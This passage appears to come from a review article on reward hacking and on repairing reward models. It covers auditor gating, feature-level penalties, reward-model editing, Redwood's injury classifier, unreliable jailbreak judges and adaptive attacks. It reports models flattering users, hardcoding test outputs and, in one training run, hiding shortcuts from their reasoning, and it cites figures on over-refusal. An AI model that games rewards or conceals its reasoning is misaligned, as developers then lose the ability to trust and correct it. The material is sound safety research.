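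### Multiplying the reward by the Auditor's confidence

When the contest is over, the team freezes the Auditor and trains a new policy on

gated reward = proxy reward × (Auditor's confidence)^γ

The exponent γ sets how severe the gate is. The team set it to 2 for two of its tasks and 3 for the third, which involved writing code.

To test how well the Auditor separates honest answers from exploits, the team compared 500 of each, all of which the reward model had scored above 0.85. The reward model's average score was 0.91 for the honest answers and 0.89 for the exploits, while the Auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for the honest answers and 0.21 for the exploits. The gate has the following effect on two answers with exactly these values.

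| γ | Honest answer's reward | Exploit's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gate) | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

Without the gate, a policy has almost no incentive to prefer the honest answer over a dishonest one. With γ = 2, the honest answer earns 18 times as much as the dishonest one, but it loses a fifth of its own reward because the Auditor's judgment is never quite certain. Beigi and colleagues found that raising γ beyond the values they chose reduced hacking further but also began to suppress good answers.

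The multiplication can reverse a correct ranking if an ordinary reward model's scores are negative, which can happen because the Bradley-Terry loss fixes only the differences between scores. Under a gate with γ = 2, an exploit with a score of −2 and a confidence of 0.21 would rise to −0.09, while an honest answer with a score of −1 and a confidence of 0.89 would rise only to −0.79. Developers have to shift the scores above zero before applying the gate.

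The test with 1,000 answers may also make the Auditor look better than it is. All the Auditor's honest training examples came from the preference data and all its dishonest ones from the Hacker, so it may partly have learned to recognise the Hacker's style. The honest answers in the test came from the same pool as the honest training examples. GPT-4, which judged only the text, separated honest and dishonest answers less well, with average scores of 0.78 and 0.34.

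### Separating the samples from the gate

Beigi and colleagues measured three kinds of hacking. They measured sycophancy as the share of cases in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. They measured code gaming as the share of programming solutions that GPT-4 judged to exploit the visible tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program. They measured padding by the length of the answers.

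The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. One row is a control in which the team used the Hacker's answers to retrain the reward model in the ordinary way, without an Auditor.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code gaming | Problems solved on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
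| With a drift penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Hacker and Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The gated policy was nearly as helpful as the one from plain reinforcement learning and far less sycophantic. It also solved the most programming problems on hidden tests. This is good evidence that the lower gaming rate is real, because even if GPT-4 misses a trick, a program full of copied outputs fails on new inputs.

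The control separates the effect of the Hacker's attack answers from the effect of the gate in the improvement over Adv-RM, which finds its attack answers through disagreement between two reward models. Replacing those answers with the Hacker's lowered sycophancy by 4.5 percentage points and code gaming by 4.1. Replacing retraining with the gate lowered them by a further 6.7 and 13.9 percentage points. The gate therefore accounts for about 60% of the improvement in sycophancy and 77% of the improvement in code gaming. The split is similar for Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

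The team's explanation is that retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor checks answers throughout training. This is unconvincing because the retrained reward model also scores every answer throughout training and, like that model, the Auditor is not updated during training.

A likelier reason is that the gate corrects the reward more strongly. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient on an attack pair becomes small once the honest answer scores well above the attack answer, so the attack answer may keep most of its score. The gate removes nearly all of that score. The Auditor may also have benefited from its checked examples of honest answers.

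Comparing the gate with plain reinforcement learning overstates the gate's effect, because the gated training also included a drift penalty. The team ran another experiment to test how much the Auditor itself contributed. With randomly chosen examples of dishonest answers, the Auditor ranked an honest answer above an exploit only 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Policies trained with this Auditor had a sycophancy rate of 49.2% and a gaming rate of 39.6%, slightly better than with a drift penalty alone. The full filter raised the Auditor's accuracy to 82%, and the rates fell to 36.4% and 18.4%. Most of the improvement over a drift penalty therefore depended on the Auditor's ability to distinguish honest answers from exploits.

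The filter worked nearly as well without C. With G alone, accuracy was 78% and the gaming rate was 21.7%. With examples that the team had verified using each task's own measure, the figures were 80% and 19.8%, so the automatic labels were at least as useful as verified ones.

The team also tried training the Hacker on the gated reward itself, and the share of its answers that were exploits fell from 71% to 44%. Good answers also earn a high gated reward, so this Hacker could score well without exploiting flaws.

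### The frozen Auditor and new kinds of hacking

Beigi and colleagues argue that a frozen Auditor is safe because it has already faced a Hacker that was trying to evade it, and ordinary policy training puts less pressure on it. Freezing also keeps the reward stable while the policy learns. But they did not compare a frozen Auditor with one that keeps learning, and their results cast some doubt on the safety claim. Code gaming still rose from 3.8% before reinforcement learning to 18.4% after it, so the policy found many solutions that the gate let through. Those solutions would make good attack samples for another round.

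An Auditor may also encounter a kind of hacking it wasn't trained on. The team trained the Auditor on one kind and tested it on all three.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor, plain reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Padding | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
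| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Protection carried over well between sycophancy and padding. An Auditor trained on either one ranked answers from the other correctly 75% to 77% of the time.

Transfer to and from code gaming is weaker than it looks. The Auditor's accuracy in these cases was only 55% to 62%, and a drift penalty alone might have done about as well. With only that penalty, Llama-2-7B reached 57.6% sycophancy, a response length of 271 tokens and 47.9% code gaming in the main experiment, where its starting rates matched those in the transfer experiment. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or padding reduced code gaming no more than the penalty alone did.

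Hacking transferred more readily than the defence did. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Developers who audit only the kind of hacking they expect may therefore miss other kinds that come with it.

The method also needs access to the reward model's activations, which rules out reward models that a company offers only as an online service. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may miss errors in the preference data itself. If people preferred flattering answers, flattery lies in the direction that the filter treats as honest.

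### Penalising part of an inferred reward

The gate lowers an answer's whole reward, including any part the answer deserved. *IR³*, by an overlapping team also led by Beigi, tries to separate the deserved part from the undeserved part. It starts from the reconstructed reward described earlier, a separate network, so developers do not need the original reward model. The repair then has four steps.

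1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler features, analyses the last layer of the reconstructed reward. Only a few features are active for any one answer, and the reward is the sum of their contributions plus a constant.
2. The developers collect examples of known hacking, perhaps 100 to 500, and calculate how much each feature adds to their reward.
3. They flag a feature if its average contribution to these examples is positive and more than two standard deviations above its average on general text.
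4. They add up the flagged features as the hacking part of the reward and the others as the clean part, and fine-tune the policy on a new reward:

new reward = clean part − η × hacking part

Suppose one answer's reward has a clean part of 2.0 and a hacking part of 1.5, and another's has 2.5 and 0.2. The original reward adds the parts and puts the first answer ahead, 3.5 to 2.7. Dropping the hacking part puts the second ahead, 2.5 to 2.0. Subtracting the hacking part from the clean part, with η = 1, widens that lead to 2.3 to 0.5, so training pushes the policy much harder toward the second answer.

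In an experiment with a known gold reward, the hacked policy's proxy reward was 1.86 higher than its gold reward. Dropping the part of the reward that came from features flagged as hacking reduced this gap to 0.62 and raised the gold reward from 3.52 to 4.21. Subtracting that part instead reduced the gap to 0.41 and raised the gold reward to 4.38. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer rewarding the flagged features, rather than from penalizing them.

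Another experiment dealt with a model that was too cautious. The flagged features included stock refusals, hedging and phrases about safety, which a model also needs when it refuses a harmful request, so a crude penalty on them could have made the model less safe. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while correct refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

A version without reinforcement learning samples 16 answers to each prompt, picks the one that scores highest on the new reward and fine-tunes the model to imitate it. This left a gap of 0.71 and a refusal rate of 11.5% on harmless requests, and it took 5 to 10 hours of GPU time instead of 20 to 50.

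The method needs examples of the hacking, so someone must find it first. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method's use against unexpected flaws. An adversary could supply the examples, but the repair would then be only as broad as the adversary's search.

### Editing a reward model's last layer

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, repair the original reward model without any training. In most reward models, the last step is a weighted sum of the final activations:

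reward = w · h

Here h is the list of activations for an answer, and w is the list of weights. HARVE searches for the directions in which h moves when the reward model scores a bad answer too highly, then makes w less sensitive to them.

For each type of flaw, the researchers take pairs of a good answer and a hacked one, and keep only the pairs in which the hacked answer scores higher. They subtract the good answer's activations from the hacked answer's and average the differences. This gives one direction per type of flaw. A matrix P then projects any list of numbers onto the space that these directions span, and the edit is

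new w = w − α × P w

where α sets its strength.

In the earlier two-feature worked example, the reward model gave quality and a surface cue a weight of 1 each, so w = (1, 1). The attack answer was 1 lower in quality and 2 higher in the cue, so the direction is (−1, 2). The part of w along this direction is (−0.2, 0.4).

| Strength α | Weight on quality | Weight on the cue | Honest answer's lead |
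|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

In general, the edit multiplies the hacked answers' average lead by 1 − α, so removing the whole component (α = 1) only produces a tie. To put the good answers ahead, developers have to set α above 1. Liu and colleagues selected values from 1.1 to 2.5 for their eight reward models. The cue also keeps some of its weight, because the direction mixes the extra cue with the loss of quality. With α = 1.25, an answer that is worse by 1 in quality can still win if its cue advantage is more than 2.5.

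To test the method, the researchers assembled 1,203 pairs of good and hacked answers covering 13 types of flaw. Most pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two lawyers drafted or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to add a single flaw, such as an invented authority, while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs. Some reward models did very badly on particular flaws. GRM-Llama-3.2, for example, preferred the good answer only 21% of the time when the hacked answer left out necessary caveats.

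The researchers edited each reward model to remove the three or four types of flaw on which it did worst. On new pairs of those types, the average share of correct rankings rose from 62% to 86%. Fine-tuning on the same training pairs, mixed with general preference data, reached 70% at best. These averages are calculated from the individual models' results, and the 24-point gain is larger than the 21.1 points the researchers report in their text.

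The fine-tuning may have been too light for a fair comparison. It barely changed several of the reward models, although it raised RM-Mistral from 68% to 84%.

Side effects were small on average but uneven. Three of the eight reward models got slightly worse, by up to 1.9 points, on types of flaw that the edit did not target. Average accuracy on the hard section of RM-Bench, a general test, rose from 56% to 62%, and about half of that gain came from RM-Mistral. The researchers also looked at RM-Bench when they chose α, so it is not an independent test. GRM-Llama-3.2's accuracy doubled from 32% to 64% on chat questions but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

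Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on an edited reward model, so HARVE is untested under the optimisation pressure that makes reward flaws dangerous. A policy could still exploit any direction that the examples did not reveal. Another round would need only new pairs and some arithmetic, but each round removes more of what the reward model uses to recognise good answers.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

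A penalty can also work as designed without stopping the behaviour it targets. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

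During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who watched only the words would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The penalty discouraged writing about shortcuts, and a model can avoid it by taking a shortcut without mentioning it.

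Google's comparison with a similar run, in which the reasoning no longer affected the reward, supports this explanation. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. However, the comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it does not show whether the penalty also caused the rise in shortcuts, which could have come from ordinary training on a flawed reward.

Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had argued for the same rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, after OpenAI found that models under enough training pressure learn to write reasoning that hides their intentions. He recommends training only on the final output and never on the signals developers use to detect misbehaviour.

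The rule is easy to break by accident. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning traces to the reward function while Anthropic was training its Mythos model. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed a smaller number of traces in Opus 4.6.

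An Auditor carries a similar risk, since a policy earns the full reward for any exploit the Auditor misses. The Hacker is deliberately trained to find such exploits, and the policy's training could unintentionally have the same effect. Developers can check for this with a measure that is not part of the reward, as the hidden programming tests did for code gaming. A falling rate of detected exploits is weak evidence that the policy is exploiting the reward less if the same detector supplied the penalty.

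### Reward changes at AI companies

Companies have documented changes to their rewards, but the best-known cases did not begin with an adversarial search. OpenAI removed the reward that led its models to talk about goblins after the habit had become noticeable. Google learned the effect of its misplaced penalty by analysing an existing run.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) shows the reasoning of a frontier model that exploited its reward when it was supposed to be repairing a small code repository. Nobody had planted the flaw for an experiment. The researchers wrote that the only general remedy so far was to "manually monitor agents for unintended behavior", and they doubted that this would remain practical as agents' work became more complex. Such monitoring finds a flaw only after a policy has begun to exploit it.

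None of these cases shows an adversarial search leading to a changed reward that was then used to train a released model. Adv-RM comes closer, but its team built the repaired reward models and the policies for research and did not retrain the large reward models it had attacked.

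## What makes attack samples worth training on

Retraining, gating and editing a reward all start from attack samples, and bad samples can make the reward worse. Li and colleagues made one judge far easier to fool by training it on the ten strings that had flipped the most verdicts. Whether samples help depends mainly on five properties, all of which developers can measure.

| Property | How to measure it | Damage when it is missing |
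|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Have people check a share of the labels | The model learns new errors |
| Plausibility | Estimate how often the policy would write something similar | The repair fixes flaws that no policy will exploit |
| Breadth | Leave one kind of attack out of the training and test on it | The model learns to recognise particular attacks (overfitting) |
| Strength | Attack the repaired model again and record the time, queries or edits needed | The model looks safe because the attack was weak |
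| Moderate amount | Track accuracy on ordinary data and the share of good answers rejected | The samples swamp the ordinary data, and the model rejects good answers |

A 2022 project at Redwood Research had trouble with several of these, and its team later explained why.

### The injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood's researchers to build a system that would never fail in one particular way, however unusual the input. They chose injuries in stories as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. The system reads three sentences of fan fiction and adds a fourth in which nobody gets hurt. A language model generates a sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters estimates the probability that it introduces an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates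 another.

The classifier only filtered text, so its mistakes did not affect what the language model learned. But it scores text much as a reward model does, and when it scores an injury as safe, the mistake resembles a reward model overrating a bad answer.

The team first trained the classifier on ordinary stories, then added samples from three kinds of adversary and retrained it after each.

- Unaided contractors wrote story excerpts on a web page that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit a sample if they believed it described an injury and the score was below 5%.
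- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' samples, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier failed to flag.
- Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

This produced 18,910 samples, and people labelled all of them. For every sample added, the team removed an ordinary one, so the training set stayed at 166,210 samples and its size can't explain any improvement.

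| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary text | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Raters' preference for filtered text (50% means no difference) | 49.3% | 49.4% |

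Failures took about twice as long to find, and ordinary performance stayed the same. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, which suggests that most of the remaining flaws predated the training.

The team set the threshold at about 0.2%, which rejected a quarter of harmless sentences. This did little harm because a story can continue in many ways, so the language model proposed another sentence. But a reward model that marked down a quarter of all good answers would teach a policy to avoid those answers.

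### The team's later assessment

Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, said in the podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing compared to what we originally hoped for". Adversarial training had not measurably improved reliability on ordinary text, and he thought other kinds of attack probably still worked. The team later regretted the positive tone of its first announcement.

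The goal was a system in which nobody could find a failure, but random sampling still found some. The random test could hardly have shown an improvement, because the original classifier missed only two injuries in about 100,000 samples. A classifier with the same failure rate would miss none in about one such test out of seven.

The classifier also still had blatant failures. After publication, a team member used the rewriting tool for about 40 minutes to produce a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, with nonsensical dialogue at the end. The classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass.

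The team blamed this partly on its instructions. It had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the injury, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone's throat had been slit the day before. The training data therefore contained few disguised descriptions of blatant injuries, and the classifier didn't learn to catch them.

Many contractors also found a simple trick and reused it. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting samples with the tool, so the tricks kept working. More frequent updates would have forced contractors to look for new ones. The team suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of these particular attacks. The timed tests could not rule this out, because they used the same kinds of attack as the training.

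The classifier had not learned the tool-assisted samples well either. With a threshold of 50%, it would have let through more than 99% of those held back for validation, although most described injuries. At the threshold actually used, even a slightly raised score counted as a detection.

### Who decides whether an attack succeeded

Redwood's labellers rejected most of the attack samples. They agreed with only 46% of the samples that unaided contractors had submitted as injuries, and they judged 62% of the tool-assisted samples and 21% of the paraphrases to be injurious. If the team had assumed that every sample was a real failure, about two-thirds of the new labels would have been wrong. The earlier worked example showed that one mislabelled pair can shift a reward model as much as a correct one.

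Developers who can't afford human labels usually rely on an automated judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests this practice on jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to give harmful answers when it should refuse. The researchers ran five attacks on four models, kept the answers that the judge StrongREJECT flagged as harmful, and collected 6,642 human ratings. People considered only 1,437 of these answers harmful. Four other judges did little better than guessing on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

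The title exaggerates how bad judges are in general, because the sample leaves out everything that StrongREJECT rated safe, including plain refusals that almost any judge would recognise. But flagged answers are the ones a developer would collect for training, so the result is directly relevant to attack samples.

Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's errors. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a recorded success, even against a model that never gave a harmful answer. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some types of request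 they were almost unanimous and still wrong.

The choice of judge can also change which model looks weakest. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 hostile prompts to each of seven models and scored the answers in two ways. A simple rule counted an attack as successful unless the answer contained a stock refusal phrase or had fewer than 50 characters. The second method used the language model Phi-4 to judge whether the answer contained harmful content.

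| Model | Successful attacks, by the rule | Successful attacks, by Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks like the most vulnerable model under the rule but the second safest under Phi-4. The rule matched refusals with straight apostrophes but not curly ones, so it counted at least 49 of this model's refusals as successful attacks. These account for 19.6 of the 22.4 percentage points between the two attack success rates. A developer who used the rule to collect harmful answers for training a reward model would have trained it to penalise refusals.

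Phi-4's verdicts are not a reliable standard either. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated them against human labels, and Phi-4 graded its own answers along with the others. Most of the answers it judged harmful complied only partially. If only fully harmful answers count, the rate drops to 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 8.8% for Mistral-7B. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a finding that changing only the prompt template can shift judges' robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

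### Gibberish that no policy would write

Zhang and colleagues avoid the labelling problem because their attack, TOMPA, produces scrambled text that is obviously bad. One version uses the shuffled vocabulary described earlier. In another, Qwen3-8B writes an answer and a program decodes its token IDs with the vocabulary of a Llama model, which turns the sentences into fragments of code and several languages. In both versions, reinforcement learning trains the attacking model to raise the score.

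On the same leading reward model, the two-vocabulary gibberish averaged +33.64 and the shuffled gibberish +43.78, while GPT-5's reference answers averaged +17.48. A related reward model built on Qwen gave the two kinds of gibberish +16.86 and +14.81, and GPT-5's answers +8.12.

These are plainly errors, but a policy in ordinary training is unlikely to find them. The shuffled text averaged −18.15 before the attacking model had any training, yet about 1% of it already outscored GPT-5's answers, so reinforcement learning had some successes to build on. A policy that starts from fluent prose would have no such successes. In the version with two vocabularies, the reward also depended heavily on length. The first 1,792 tokens of an answer scored only about +7, and the score passed +30 only with all 2,048. A policy that wrote a few hundred tokens of the same gibberish would score lower than if it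 had answered normally.

The drift penalty is a further obstacle. Suppose the 2,048 gibberish tokens are on average 2.7 times less likely than the tokens in an ordinary answer of the same length. Under the exp(reward/β) formula given earlier, the gibberish's 26.3-point reward advantage makes up for this only if β is below about 0.013. Some developers use penalties that weak, but the policy would still have to sample the gibberish by chance before training could reinforce it.

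Nobody has reported training a reward model on TOMPA's samples, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. One reason to try it is that repairs sometimes carry over to other flaws. Li and colleagues' retrained judge stopped accepting empty responses, although its attack samples contained none. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, reward models trained partly on scrambled letters and unrelated sentences produced slightly better policies, even though a chat model is as unlikely to write such text as it is to write TOMPA's samples.

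Training on gibberish may not help much, mainly because gibberish is easy to recognise. A reward model could learn to give it low scores without changing how it scores fluent answers, much as Redwood's classifier may have learned to spot its contractors' tricks. The scrambled-letter training gave only weak protection against word swaps that leave the text readable. If labels or training time are limited, developers would probably do better to use them on bad answers the policy might actually write.

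One way to find such answers is to read what policies wrote when they hacked a reward. Li and colleagues inspected all 13,190 wrongly accepted responses from their training runs. They found 33 that repeated a marker from the chat format and more than 200 that resembled the phrase "You are a helpful assistant". Their search had also produced both kinds, which they take as validation of their attack. But these examples were less than 2% of the total, and most of the rest were the empty responses that the search had missed.

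### Breadth and overfitting

Developers can detect overfitting only by testing on a kind of attack that they left out of training. Li and colleagues tested Omni-Judge on strings from other model families and found that random sampling had given it no general protection.

Stronger training against one kind of attack can raise or lower a model's resistance to other kinds. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* measures this with the rank correlation between training strength and resistance, which is 1 if resistance always rises as training gets stronger. For reward models trained on character and word edits, the correlation was 0.92 for resistance to the same edits and 0.67 for resistance to plausible word swaps. For the rerankers that search engines use, stronger training on these edits tended to make attacks that insert sentences more successful.

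The same weakness appears in defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) finds that adversarial training remains brittle when its samples cover too few attack strategies. Defences that did well against fixed attacks let up to 50% of attacks through once the attacker adapted to them. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, chosen because the models were vulnerable to them, so the figure probably overstates the average failure rate.

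### An adversary that adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that developers should test a defence against adversaries that adapt to it and have plenty of computing power. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) shows how much this can matter by testing one defence on 100 harmful requests. The defence checks inputs and outputs and involves no adversarial training, but a repaired reward needs the same kind of test.

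| Attacker | Requests that succeed without the defence | Requests that succeed with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 33 | 11 |
| Attacker that can't see the model's replies | 70 | 41 |
| Adaptive attacker | 72 | 48 |

The defence cut successful attacks by two-thirds in the fixed test but by only one-third against the adaptive attacker. Most of the increase in successful attacks did not depend on seeing the model's replies. The fixed attacks were therefore weak, and a better attacker would have exposed this even without adapting to each reply.

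*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. The attacker learns from a growing collection of its own most successful prompts. In the final test, it makes 40 attempts on each of 85 harmful requests, for a total of 3,400.

However, its reward comes from StrongREJECT, and people rejected most of StrongREJECT's positive verdicts in the study of judges. An attacker trained on those verdicts may partly learn to fool the judge instead of the model. Its success rate could then overstate the model's weakness, and its samples would carry wrong labels, so a stronger attacker needs a more reliable check on whether its attacks succeed.

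An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection and an attempt to train an attacker against it. In most set-ups the attacker never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not present this as a success because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Developers who attack a repaired reward can run the same search on the unrepaired version. If the search finds nothing there either, it is too weak to test the repair.

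### How many samples to add

Too many copies of a correct sample can also do damage. In the two-feature worked example, one training step on the attack pair lowered the weight on the surface cue from 1 to 0.27. A second step lowers it to −0.04, close to the ideal of zero, but further steps overshoot.

| Training | Weight on quality | Weight on the cue | Extra cue that makes a better answer lose |
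|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps on the attack pair | 1.71 | −0.41 | 4.1 |
| The same five steps, each followed by one on an ordinary pair | 2.12 | −0.10 | 20 |

The last column concerns an answer that is 1 unit better in quality than its rival. After five steps on the attack pair alone, the reward model ranks this answer lower if it has more than 4.1 extra units of the cue. A good medical answer might lose simply because it needs technical terms. Mixing in ordinary pairs mostly prevents this, since in those pairs the better answer also has more of the cue.

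Real models show the same pattern. REFORM's reward model fell almost to chance on ordinary comparisons after further training on attack pairs alone, and Adv-RM's policies did worse when the reward model had trained on more than about 1,000 attack pairs. The right number of attack samples also depends on how varied they are and how much ordinary data is mixed in with them. Attack samples made up about 11% of both the final training set in Redwood's project and the 180,000 examples Zhao and colleagues used to repair their judges. Neither team reported trying other shares, so the match may be a coincidence.

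Developers can measure over-rejection by counting the good answers that a repaired model turns down. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* compares over-rejection across defences for one Qwen model. Adding a reminder to the prompt lowered attack success by 11.7 percentage points for each extra percentage point of harmless requests refused, while the layered defence lowered it by only 2.9 points.

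## Failures that a search over inputs cannot find

An adversary that attacks a repaired model and finds nothing may have stopped too early. Paul Christiano made this point in 2018 about systems for which good average performance is not enough, because a single failure could do irreversible damage. He imagined an adversary that needs 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure. Testing would then inevitably miss some failures that appear later, because the world is far more complex than any training procedure.

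### A year of testing

Suppose the Nth failure appears after a total of 2^N seconds of search, and deployed copies of the model run into failures as fast as the adversary does.

| Search | Total machine-seconds | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| One machine for a day | 86,400 | 16 |
| One machine for a year | 32 million | 24 |
| 1,000 machines for a year | 32 billion | 34 |
| A million copies in use for a year | 32 trillion | 44 |

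Searching a thousand times as much finds only ten more failures. With 1,000 machines, the developers would find the 34th failure after about 200 days and the 35th after about 400, so they would see no new failures in the last five months of the year. A million copies in use would reach the 35th failure in under ten hours.

The numbers are illustrative. Ordinary users don't search for failures, so they would come across them more slowly, but attackers do search. Nobody knows whether each failure takes twice as long to find as the one before. Even so, testing would produce the same record for a model with only 34 failures as for one with 44.

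Evan Hubinger, then working at OpenAI, calculated how much a clean record is worth in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). A model has behaved acceptably in all n test runs and will get m runs in use. If the runs are independent and alike, and the testers initially consider every failure rate equally likely, then

chance of at least one failure in use = m / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over 10,000 runs in use, 50% over a million and 99% over 100 million. If a single failure is tolerable, the risk is lower, since the chance of two or more failures over 10,000 runs is only about 0.01%.

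Developers can learn more by measuring how close each test came to a failure than by only counting failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They measured the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer. The highest probability in a set of requests grew predictably with the size of the set, because its negative logarithm fell as a power of the number of requests.

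For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests causes a failure once in 10^8 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 causes one once in 10^4. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 should cause a failure once in 100 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 once in 10. A small test would record no failures, yet large-scale use would produce them regularly.

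Jones and colleagues used at most 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that requests in use come from the same source as the test requests. It would miss a model that misbehaves only when a request contains a secret password, because results from requests without the password would not reveal the jump in probability.

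### Malign and benign failures

Christiano does not think developers can eliminate every failure, or that they need to. In a benign failure, a system meets a situation it cannot handle and behaves erratically, or an attacker exploits the weakness. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. Benign failures can be disastrous when the stakes are high, but they do not systematically work against what people want.

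Christiano is more hopeful about malign failures because they require competence. Gradient descent makes a model competent only at what it does during training, so a malign failure has to use parts of the model that are already active on training data. Developers could therefore look for those parts by studying how the model handles ordinary inputs, without knowing which input would trigger the failure. He warns that this argument is subtle and easy to get wrong.

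The two kinds of failure can also overlap. His example is a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the search can work against the person. A reward model and the policy trained on it are related in much the same way, so an ordinary mistake in the reward can lead to a malign failure in the policy.

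### Making the adversary's task easier

Christiano listed several ways to help an adversary find failures that a plain search would miss.

- Give it interpretability tools, which show what happens inside the model, to point it towards likely failures.
- Count it as a success if the adversary gets the model to think in a way that could lead to catastrophe in other situations, even if nothing bad happens in this one.
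- Let it alter some of the model's internal computation. Its powers need limits, because an adversary with full control could make any model fail.
- Change the form of the model's inputs so that they are easier to fake.
- Combine the search with verification, which tries to prove that no input causes bad behaviour.
- Strengthen the adversary through amplification, for example by letting a person work with many copies of the model.

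Interpretability tools can lose their value if developers train a model against what the tools reveal, because training may remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. Google's misplaced penalty had a similar effect when it made a model less likely to disclose its shortcuts. Christiano thinks developers should treat even one visible route to catastrophe as a near miss and rethink the project, unless they are very confident in their tools.

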